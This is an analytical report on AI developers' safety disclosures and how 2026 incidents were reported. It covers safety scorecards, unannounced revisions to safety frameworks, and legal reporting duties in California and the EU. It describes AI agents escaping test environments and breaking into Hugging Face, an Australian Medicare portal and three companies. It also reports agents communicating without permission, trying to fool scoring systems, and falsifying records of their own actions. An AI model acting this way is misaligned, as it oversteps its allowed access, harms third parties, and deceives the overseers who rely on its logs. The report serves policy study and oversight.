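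Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta got a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Grades for information sharing were generally higher, ranging from a B+ for Anthropic to a D- for DeepSeek and Mistral. Even the companies that were fairly open did poorly on planning for existential risk, the weakest area, where the best grade was a D+.

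One of the ten indicators for information sharing covers a company's public commitments, procedures, and record on reporting serious incidents to governments and other developers. The experts didn't grade this indicator separately, and each could decide how much weight to give it, so Anthropic's B+ doesn't show how well Anthropic reports incidents. The information-sharing area also includes whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence for now. A company that hid nothing could still get a lower grade for disagreeing with that call.

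Incident reporting is also hard to score from public evidence, because a careful developer that finds and announces its own failures can look worse than one that reports nothing. The score should depend partly on whether the developer has a procedure that would catch incidents.

Small gaps between the final scores mean little. Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87, and a single expert could have reversed that order by raising one grade slightly. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

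### Why the rankings conflict

The three scoring projects put some companies in very different places.

| Company | Wan and colleagues, 2025 | Future of Life Institute, 2026 | Wang and colleagues, evidence to end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Middle group | C+ | 80% |
| OpenAI | Middle group | C | 83% |
| Google | Middle group | C | 77% |
| Meta | Middle group | D+ | 67% |
| IBM | 95 out of 100 | Not graded | 53% |
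| DeepSeek | Middle group | F | Not included |
| Mistral | Bottom group | F | Not included |
| xAI | 14 out of 100 | F | Not included |

The three projects' results are similar for the lowest-scoring companies. xAI and Mistral do badly in both projects that include them, and Meta trails Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in all three. The results differ mostly on which companies do best. IBM is far ahead on general transparency but close to average on the White House promises, which included testing for weapons risks and protecting model weights. OpenAI came first on those promises but was fifth of the six companies that the transparency index has scored in every edition.

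The differences come more from the questions than from errors in scoring. The transparency index is the more useful source on whether a developer used copyrighted books. For catastrophic risk, the grades for risk assessment and safety frameworks are more relevant, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are close together on those. All three got a C+ for risk assessment. The institute puts OpenAI slightly ahead because the company ran a broader set of tests and involved more outside testers.

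The reviews are also limited by their age. The transparency index scored models that companies had chosen as their flagships by May 2025, and the White House study stopped at the end of 2024, so neither can show whether SB 53 made developers more open. The institute's evidence ends three months before OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level.

### Promises that changed after publication

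A developer can revise its safety framework after researchers have graded it. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and compared successive versions from seven of the developers, promise by promise. He marked each promise as kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved to another document or added. He counted a change as material if it altered, for example, what the promise covered, what triggered it, who had to act or how binding it was.

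Zhu then read the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, and asked whether a reader would learn that this promise had changed in this direction. Eight of the revisions he traced came with such an account, and between them they contained 392 material changes:

- The accounts clearly announced 140 of them.
- They pointed to another 134 only in general terms, for example by mentioning a type of promise without explaining what had happened to it.
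- They didn't mention the remaining 118 at all.

The share of unannounced changes is therefore 30% (118 of 392) if a vague mention counts as an announcement, and 64% (252 of 392) if it doesn't. Both figures exclude xAI, which published no account of any of its four revisions. Counting xAI's 88 material changes as unannounced would raise the 64% to 71%. The figures also exclude most of Anthropic's smaller revisions, for which it published a marked-up copy showing every edit.

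Excluding new promises, about three-quarters of the material changes across all twelve revisions weakened, removed or moved a promise. By the stricter measure, developers did not announce 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a promise.

One danger threshold in Google DeepMind's framework, for example, concerns a model that speeds up AI research. The old version described a speedup such as doubling the pace of 2020 to 2024, while the new version refers only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Without a number or a baseline period, outsiders will find it much harder to argue that a model has crossed the threshold.

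OpenAI had promised to keep enabling external research and government access. The next version of the document left outside evaluation to the company's discretion, and none of the twelve items in the changelog mentioned this. Anthropic's largest revision, in 2026, contained 86 material changes, 58 of which it didn't announce, by the stricter measure. One removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

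Zhu doesn't infer that anyone meant to hide these changes. The people who write a changelog may describe the new policies they worked on and forget to mention deleted clauses. Some of the weaker promises may also have been sensible corrections. Either way, an auditor in Illinois who checks a company against its current framework will treat every unannounced change as if it had always been there.

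SB 53 doesn't seem to have solved the problem of unannounced changes. The share of changes that went unannounced was 60% in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in the five after it, but the two groups contain different companies, with only Anthropic and Google DeepMind in both. Anthropic's share rose from 56% to 67% and DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%, so their combined share hardly changed. There is also no sign that the threat of fines made developers loosen their promises faster, since the share of changes that weakened them was 78% before the law and 72% after. With so few revisions, a moderate effect in either direction could easily go undetected.

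California and the EU's code require developers to explain a revision but not to list every change. Zhu proposes requiring a full list, which would take little work because software can produce a marked-up copy automatically. The copy would reveal nothing new to attackers, who can already compare the two versions. Its main weakness is that important changes can get lost among punctuation corrections, so a short list of the material changes would be better.

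The study's weakness is that no second person checked the coding. Anthropic's Claude models did the first pass and the repeat checks, and Zhu, who wrote the rules and had a hypothesis to test, settled the disputes. When two other Claude models coded a sample, their agreement with him on which changes were announced was about 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.667 is the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were about whether a vague mention counted. The unannounced share of that sample was 52% and 55% in the other models' coding and 58% in his. The exact percentages are uncertain, but only a much larger error would overturn the finding that readers miss a lot.

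### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google disclose about three kinds of risk

Scores hide how differently the three leading developers describe the same dangers.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | The August risk report names AI research and chemical and biological weapons as main threats, and omits hacking | Rated Astra "Critical" for hacking and described what it did in tests | Sets thresholds in its framework, but dropped the figure for AI research |
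| Behaviour that evades oversight | Rates the risk from misaligned models "low", up from "very low" | Reported how often models attacked tempting targets outside their task: 56% for Sol and never for Astra | Added misalignment to its framework |
| Models used inside the company | Includes them in periodic risk reports | Should assess them before wide internal use rather than after, according to the Future of Life Institute | Added internal use to its framework |

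OpenAI's evidence about Astra's dangerous capabilities combines counts, which someone with the records could check, with a judgement that those counts make the model "Critical". Anthropic's experts might read the same test records and choose a different label. The Future of Life Institute asks OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind for measurable thresholds, but DeepMind's revision moved away from them.

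Behaviour that evades oversight is the hardest of the three to compare. OpenAI's 56% comes from one test run without the usual safeguards, while Anthropic's "low" is an overall judgement. A model could score 56% on OpenAI's test and still deserve a "low" rating if good monitors caught every attempt. The institute's experts praised Anthropic's tests for scheming (a model deceiving people to pursue its own aims) and the company's effort to draw out such behaviour. If each developer also ran the other two developers' tests and published the results, readers could at least compare the models on the same tasks.

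AI developers have disclosed the least about how they use their models internally. The institute's survey included three questions about this, but four of the nine companies didn't answer the survey. The experts also found it unclear who at Google DeepMind, other than its executives, could stop a deployment. Some companies' frameworks cover internal use, but a promise to assess that use is less informative than the assessments Anthropic has published. Anthropic has also made one of its own promises harder to track by withdrawing three earlier versions of a document that describes how it complies with the new laws. As Zhu points out, readers can see Anthropic's list of what changed but can't check it against the earlier versions.

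Some omissions, such as the names of the software in which Astra found flaws, have an obvious security reason. There is no such reason to omit the figure from DeepMind's threshold, because knowing that DeepMind worries about a doubling in the pace of research would not help anyone carry out an attack.

System cards and risk reports also come out on different schedules. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns these documents into trading cards, dates Astra's system card to September 2026, the month OpenAI announced the "Critical" rating, and puts its length at 28,000 words, or about two hours of reading. Anthropic's risk reports come out less often. The site lists five Anthropic models released from April to July 2026, between the February and August risk reports. A reader who wants to know about a new model has to rely on its system card, which covers only that model, until the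 next risk report explains how the company sees the combined danger.

### Chinese and open-weight developers

The Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, and the French developer Mistral, had not published safety frameworks when the Future of Life Institute graded them. These companies do publish some information about individual models. Free Systems lists 2026 model cards for DeepSeek's V4-Pro and two Mistral models, as well as for Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer. The institute's experts also credited Alibaba with disclosing more than its Chinese peers about how its models tend to misbehave.

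Low scores for Chinese companies may partly reflect a different regulatory system. The institute gave its experts a summary of China's AI rules, because American and European habits of public documentation could otherwise bias the grades. A company that deals mainly with its government may look secretive to outsiders even if officials know a great deal, though a hospital in another country that has downloaded the model still lacks that information. Companies' willingness to answer questions also depends on who asks. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, didn't respond to the transparency index in 2025 but completed the institute's survey in 2026.

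Many of these companies release their models' weights, so anyone can download a model and test its hacking skill, for example, without relying on the developer's account. These tests don't reveal what the developer knew when it decided to release the model, and companies that release weights vary widely in how much else they disclose. Wan and colleagues found that IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 out of 100, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

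Outside tests of an open model also come too late to prevent its release, and the developer can't take back the copies. The case for publishing a risk assessment before release is therefore stronger for open models than for those that stay on a company's servers, but several of the most widely used open models come from developers that have published no framework.

### Whether the statements are true and whether anyone uses them

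A developer gets the same point for publishing a careless test as a careful one if both descriptions meet the scorer's criteria. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. It includes some independent benchmark results, but these mostly measure how a public model behaves and can't confirm what happened in a private test. It doesn't grade how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose enough to judge.

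Checking a claim about a model requires testing the model, as AISI did with Astra. Its results are what one would expect if the "Critical" rating was correct, though they don't confirm every detail in OpenAI's announcement.

The evidence that scoring changes what companies publish is stronger. For the 2024 transparency index, companies released new information on an average of 16.6 questions, and some set up internal procedures for answering. The risk, as with the Toxics Release Inventory, is that companies learn to raise their scores without becoming more transparent. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports and discussed them at length with the researchers scored considerably higher. Those higher scores partly reflect real disclosure, but they may also reflect skill at answering the questions.

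Campaigners use such scores. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Kogen of an older index that ranks technology and telecommunications companies on users' rights. Kogen interviewed people at 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and found that the index gave social movements clear and newsworthy material. None of the four projects examined whether a hospital, a power company or a regulator has ever acted on a system card. The EPA has counted requests for chemical-hazard information. A similar survey could ask organisations that run AI models whether anyone there had opened the model's system card, and what they changed after reading it.

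## How the AI incidents of 2026 were reported

In the summer of 2026, AI agents left test or training environments and entered other organisations' computer systems. The agents, which carry out tasks with software tools and little supervision, ran on models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. System cards and risk reports mostly describe harm that a model might do, but developers now also had to decide what to say about things their models had already done. Nobody was hurt, and no American law clearly required the companies to report the incidents, so these cases show what developers disclose when the choice is mostly theirs.

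### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a test of hacking skill, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August.

Hugging Face told the public first, on 16 July. It announced that it had caught an AI agent in its systems and had reported the break-in to law enforcement, but it did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI got in touch the next day as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own network. OpenAI staff investigated, found some Hugging Face passwords and keys, and on 20 July asked Hugging Face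 to cancel them. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* explains that OpenAI realised both companies were investigating the same incident when it heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

OpenAI (2026) announced its role on 21 July, a day after it found out. Few companies admit to a break-in that quickly. But Hugging Face had already detected the attack, kept the evidence, published a notice and found the name of an OpenAI server in its records. A victim with a weaker security team might have had no evidence to compare with OpenAI's account.

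OpenAI released the details in stages. In its first notice, it named GPT-5.6 Sol as one of the models, described another as more capable and unreleased, and explained that both had reduced safeguards for the test. Within three days, AI executives were demanding more information, Fortune (2026) reported. At the end of July, according to Fortune, Hugging Face published an account of 23 printed pages, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its notice. OpenAI then gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference and, on 26 August, published its 38-page technical report.

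Both companies had to correct their early accounts. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* lists the changes Hugging Face made to its account of the attack's length, the data involved and the role of other organisations. OpenAI first wrote that its models had gone to Hugging Face for the test answers. Outside investigators later concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scoring system. This is more worrying because an agent that studies how to fool a scoring system could make other tests unreliable too.

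### The warnings in May and June

The most useful part of OpenAI's technical report for other developers may be its list of signals that preceded the break-in. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet when they weren't supposed to, and an internal team noticed at around the same time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of a piece of software on OpenAI's network. OpenAI took it offline and told its maker, JFrog, about the flaw the next day. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and the events that led to the break-in started a day later.

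JFrog heard about the flaw within about a day because software companies have a familiar routine for reporting flaws. OpenAI had no similar routine for reporting that its agents kept trying to get out. The company wrote that the significance of the agents' communication with one another was "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response".

This matters for any law with a deadline that runs from discovery. If one internal team's knowledge counts as discovery, a 15-day period starting on 26 May would have ended on 10 June, a month before the break-in. If only the leaders' knowledge counts, the period would have started much later, and a company could delay legal discovery by being slow to pass bad news upwards.

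An early report to California might not have prevented the attack, because the state's emergency office can't order a developer to stop a test. An internal OpenAI rule requiring such warnings to go to someone with that authority would probably have done more to prevent it. The company has since promised such a rule, with severity levels that trigger escalation and a clear statement of who can stop a test. It also wrote that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This claim is plausible but hard for outsiders to check.

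### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited three researchers to investigate: two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI didn't pay for the work. The researchers received more than a thousand complete records of agents' actions and reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another without permission and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

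The investigators' terms were much better than those of the pollution auditors in Gujarat, whom the factories paid. But OpenAI chose the investigators, agreed the scope with them and could remove any non-public information except a general description of the terms. The investigators stated at the top of their report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Any company that redacts an outside report could allow a statement like this, which tells readers whether they are missing something important without revealing anything to attackers.

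The scope was a bigger limitation. The investigators concentrated on 7 to 13 July and didn't examine the earlier incidents in training, how OpenAI had run its own investigation, or its plans to prevent a repeat. They also didn't check OpenAI's technical report, which they hadn't seen before it came out. So they could describe the agents' behaviour in great detail but couldn't explain why staff had let the test continue in June, and the only published account of that decision is OpenAI's own.

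### The Medicare portal and the public inbox

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency that administers Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after searching billions of past training and test runs. The team emailed Services Australia on 10 September.

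The email was reasonably informative. OpenAI described what the model had done, said it had no evidence that the model had seen patients' records or personal information, and offered a briefing with supporting evidence. But it presented the matter as a "security vulnerability" and sent the email to an inbox where members of the public report flaws. Services Australia's staff checked that inbox once a day. They read the email about 36 hours after it arrived and spent the next two working days establishing that the flaw was real.

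OpenAI had used the routine for coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the person who reports a flaw is usually not the one who broke in. The routine is a sensible way to handle a tip from a stranger who has found a bug, but it is too slow when a company is reporting that its own software has already broken in. If OpenAI had phoned the agency's head of security, ministers might have known that day.

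The Australian government also caused delays. The prime minister's office didn't hear about the email for nine days. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), Services Australia didn't contact OpenAI for details until 22 September. The same article cites a Guardian report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, didn't mention the break-in when he met the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, earlier that month.

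Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, rather than OpenAI, made the incident public at the United Nations on 23 September, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). The released messages show government staff had worried that OpenAI might announce the news before they were ready. Albanese complained that the company had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026).

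OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation so it could give the agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The delay created a security risk as well as a political problem. Services Australia confirmed on 15 September that the flaw still existed, so anyone else who found it could have used it throughout the month when OpenAI knew about it and the agency didn't. A short, incomplete warning would have let the agency fix the flaw.

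OpenAI apologised on 29 September for the hack of an Australian government website and promised money for cyber defences and a local response team, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). A week later, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney that the company had introduced new measures to prevent a repeat, according to Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

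### Google, Anthropic and the company that tested both

In May 2026, Google's Gemini got into the systems of three real companies that it had mistaken for targets in a hacking test. Irregular, the outside evaluator running the test, said it had notified all the relevant developers in late July, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says Google did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for a comment.

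In a short statement, Google's vice president of security engineering, Heather Adkins, said that Google had made sure the three companies knew about the incidents and had worked with the tester on changes to its procedures. Google added that the incidents had caused no damage and that it didn't regard them as misalignment, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). It also said that the model had stopped once it determined that the companies were real. If so, Gemini behaved much better than the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but the public has no independent account to confirm that it stopped.

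Within days of OpenAI's July announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations, and Meta disclosed a similar case, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic later published its own incident report, which Fischer and Presta call comprehensive, and described the incidents to investors in its October prospectus. Anthropic came forward before a journalist or a victim exposed the incidents, but it was following OpenAI, which had just made the subject front-page news.

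These are the dates for the four cases.

| Case | Break-in | Developer knew | Affected organisation knew | Public knew | Time from developer to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, from its own monitoring | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI | 1 day |
| OpenAI and Medicare | 18 June | By 12 August | 11 September | 23 September, from the prime minister | About 6 weeks |
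| Google's Gemini | May | By late July | By 18 September | 18 September, after a newspaper asked | About 7 weeks |
| Anthropic | By July | By late July | By September, according to Irregular | Late July or early August | Probably days |

The longest delays were often in noticing the incidents. OpenAI took 55 days to find the Medicare break-in and another 29 to tell the agency. A rule requiring developers to report within three days of finding an incident would have cut 26 of those 84 days. A rule to shorten the time to discovery would have to make developers search their records as tests run, so it would be more about monitoring than reporting.

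Irregular told Sabin that the Gemini case involved the same security issues as incidents with other developers' models. It was therefore the first organisation able to see that several companies shared one problem, and it warned them. Babcock & Wilcox had given no such warning about its reactor valves. But the AI laws put reporting duties on developers, not on the firms that test for them. The developers went public at different times, so readers learned about the shared fault as a series of separate accidents.

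### Why California's law didn't clearly apply

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in the state laws require death, injury or catastrophic harm. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, therefore test the Hugging Face case against the fourth, which has three parts:

- **The model must have used deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring.** The agents bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen information. But they may just have used every available means of solving the task, and in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide it.
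- **It must have happened outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour.** This part is arguably met, because OpenAI was testing hacking skill in a closed environment and hadn't planned for an attack on a real company.
- **It must show a materially higher catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest part to satisfy, because the incident caused little financial damage and no injuries, and is a long way from a disaster that kills 50 people.

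They conclude that it is unclear how the law applies. The outside investigation has since made the first part easier to argue. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied were interested in tampering with the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the records contained small falsifications that succeeded. The agents' stated aim was to trick the automatic scoring system, not people. Whether that counts as deceiving the developer depends on whether a court sees the scoring system as part of the developer's monitoring.

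Those findings came out on 26 August. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, a report to California would have been due on 4 August. A company may therefore have to decide whether an event is reportable before it has the facts it needs to do so. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that incident reports should produce such information instead of depending on it.

The other cases fit the definition even less well. Nobody was hurt through the Medicare portal, and Google says Gemini made a mistake and stopped. Fischer and Presta conclude that none of the break-outs has clearly met the states' definition. Even if one had, SB 53 would have required only a short form, which is far less informative than OpenAI's voluntary report.

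American hacking law doesn't fill the gap. According to Fischer and Presta, prosecutors must prove that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and it isn't clear who that person would be when an AI system acts by itself.

### The dispute over Europe's law

Lawyers disagree about whether the Hugging Face break-in was a serious incident under the EU AI Act. Fischer and Presta write that the Act's definition arguably doesn't cover it, because the attack didn't kill or injure anyone, disrupt critical infrastructure, violate fundamental rights or seriously damage property. They add that European Commission guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but that the guidance isn't binding.

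Fischer and Presta support the narrow reading with a link to a Lawfare article by Herbosch and Bastians (2026). That article, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, agrees that the law has gaps but argues that the Hugging Face incident did not fall into one and was reportable, though future incidents may not be.

A second dispute is about which models the law covers. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that Europe's reporting rules may not cover that model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was already on sale, but OpenAI was running it with fewer safeguards than customers get. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) says some lawyers also argue that a research exemption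 excludes such tests from the law. If they are right, the rules are weakest for the most capable models with the fewest safeguards.

OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the company didn't file a formal report about a different incident, known as "RubyGems". The AI Office knew about that incident and was in contact with OpenAI. Informal contact may inform officials quickly, but it doesn't create a standard record that they can compare with other companies' reports.

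Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) broke the news in October that the AI Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office had judged the documents the companies volunteered about the summer's incidents to be insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

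The Act requires companies to protect their models and manage their risks whether or not a serious incident has happened, so the AI Office may not need to win the argument over what counts as one. It would still have to answer the objections about internal models and research. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Fischer and Presta had already described the AI Office's October request for information as an investigation, but such a request comes before a formal investigation and commits the Commission to less.

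### Proposals to widen reporting

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information. Constantin notes that OpenAI had once opposed SB 53 and was the first major developer to ask for changes to it. OpenAI made the request nine days after its security team recorded the Medicare break-in and almost three weeks before it told Australia about it. The new wording would probably cover that break-in.

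Arnold and Llerena would go further. They want developers to report the theft of a model or a loss of control even if nobody is harmed. More generally, they would base the duty on whether an event changes what officials know about risk, for example because it was unexpected, revealed a dangerous capability or exposed a failure of security. Regulators could adjust the list over time, and could investigate when a report left questions unanswered. The proposals would treat these events differently:

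| Event | SB 53 now | OpenAI's request | Arnold and Llerena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings inside OpenAI in May and June | No | Mostly not, because few involved anyone else's systems | Probably |
| Hugging Face | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Medicare portal | Probably not | Probably | Yes |
| Gemini's three companies | Probably not | Probably | Yes |
| Theft of a model's weights, with no injuries | No | No | Yes |

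OpenAI's wording closely fits the incidents that made headlines in the summer, but it may not suit the next one. It wouldn't cover an agent that takes over its developer's own network without touching anyone else's, the kind of early warning that OpenAI overlooked in June. California's yearly review of SB 53 won't necessarily fix this, because that review doesn't have to cover the definition of a critical safety incident.

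Arnold and Llerena also list the questions a useful report should answer. OpenAI's technical report covers many of them, including how it detected the attack, what earlier signs it had seen and how the models differed from those it sells. It is less helpful on when and how the company will resume testing. The report is good for a voluntary document, but other developers don't have to match it. Arnold and Llerena point out that a company that volunteers details attracts more scrutiny than one that doesn't.

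METR wants developers to track such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, got out of test environments or faked results. The investigators METR proposes would be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. This would address the main weakness of the Hugging Face investigation if they could also examine the company's decisions.

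The proposals for California would have done little for Services Australia, because an agency in Canberra doesn't receive reports sent to Sacramento. Arnold and Llerena want governments to be able to share reports with close allies and warn vulnerable companies, and they note that the EU AI Act already lets the Commission exchange confidential information with other countries under an agreement. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek something broader, a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. A compact of principles could take years to affect what companies do. A much smaller step, a list of one emergency contact per country that every developer agreed to use, would have solved the inbox problem.

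Australia may act sooner on its own. Information Age reported that the Medicare break-in led to a government taskforce and a rapid review, and strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

### Objections to wider duties

Gailmard and colleagues warn that broad rules could flood regulators. This applies here because OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. If one run in ten million met the definition, a billion runs would produce 100 reports, about as many as the nuclear regulator's precursor programme handles in a year. At one run in 100,000, there would be 10,000 reports. The regulator could reduce the number by accepting one report for each connected series of events. One report would then cover all 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face. For minor events, Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports that combine many cases.

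Companies can also object that a short deadline takes staff away from stopping the attack and forces the company to publish mistakes. Early accounts of the Hugging Face incident did contain errors that were later corrected, but those errors did little obvious harm, while waiting for a complete account left the Medicare portal open. Arnold and Llerena propose a simple notice first and a full report after the company has dealt with the incident, which is also how the EU's code works.

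Publishing some details too soon would help attackers. OpenAI's technical report describes the flaws its agents used in JFrog's software, and publishing it in July could have exposed JFrog's other customers. OpenAI told JFrog first and helped check the fixes. It also left out the name of one affected organisation. A wider duty to tell the public would need the same exceptions, but these justify delaying particular details, not hiding the fact that a break-in happened. In August, Google could have announced that Gemini had entered three companies' systems and still withheld the companies' names and weaknesses.

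Developers may also worry that a report will be used against them. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission doesn't consider reporting a serious incident an admission of wrongdoing, but a victim could still sue over the facts in the report.

The hardest objection is that reporting rules can discourage companies from looking for problems, a concern Kolt and colleagues raised about testing. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in by going back through old records, and it then faced weeks of bad publicity and a parliamentary hearing. A developer that never searched its records would have had nothing to report. Regulators could remove the advantage of not looking by requiring every frontier developer to search its own records after a serious incident at any of them, and to report what it searched for and what it found, even if it found nothing.
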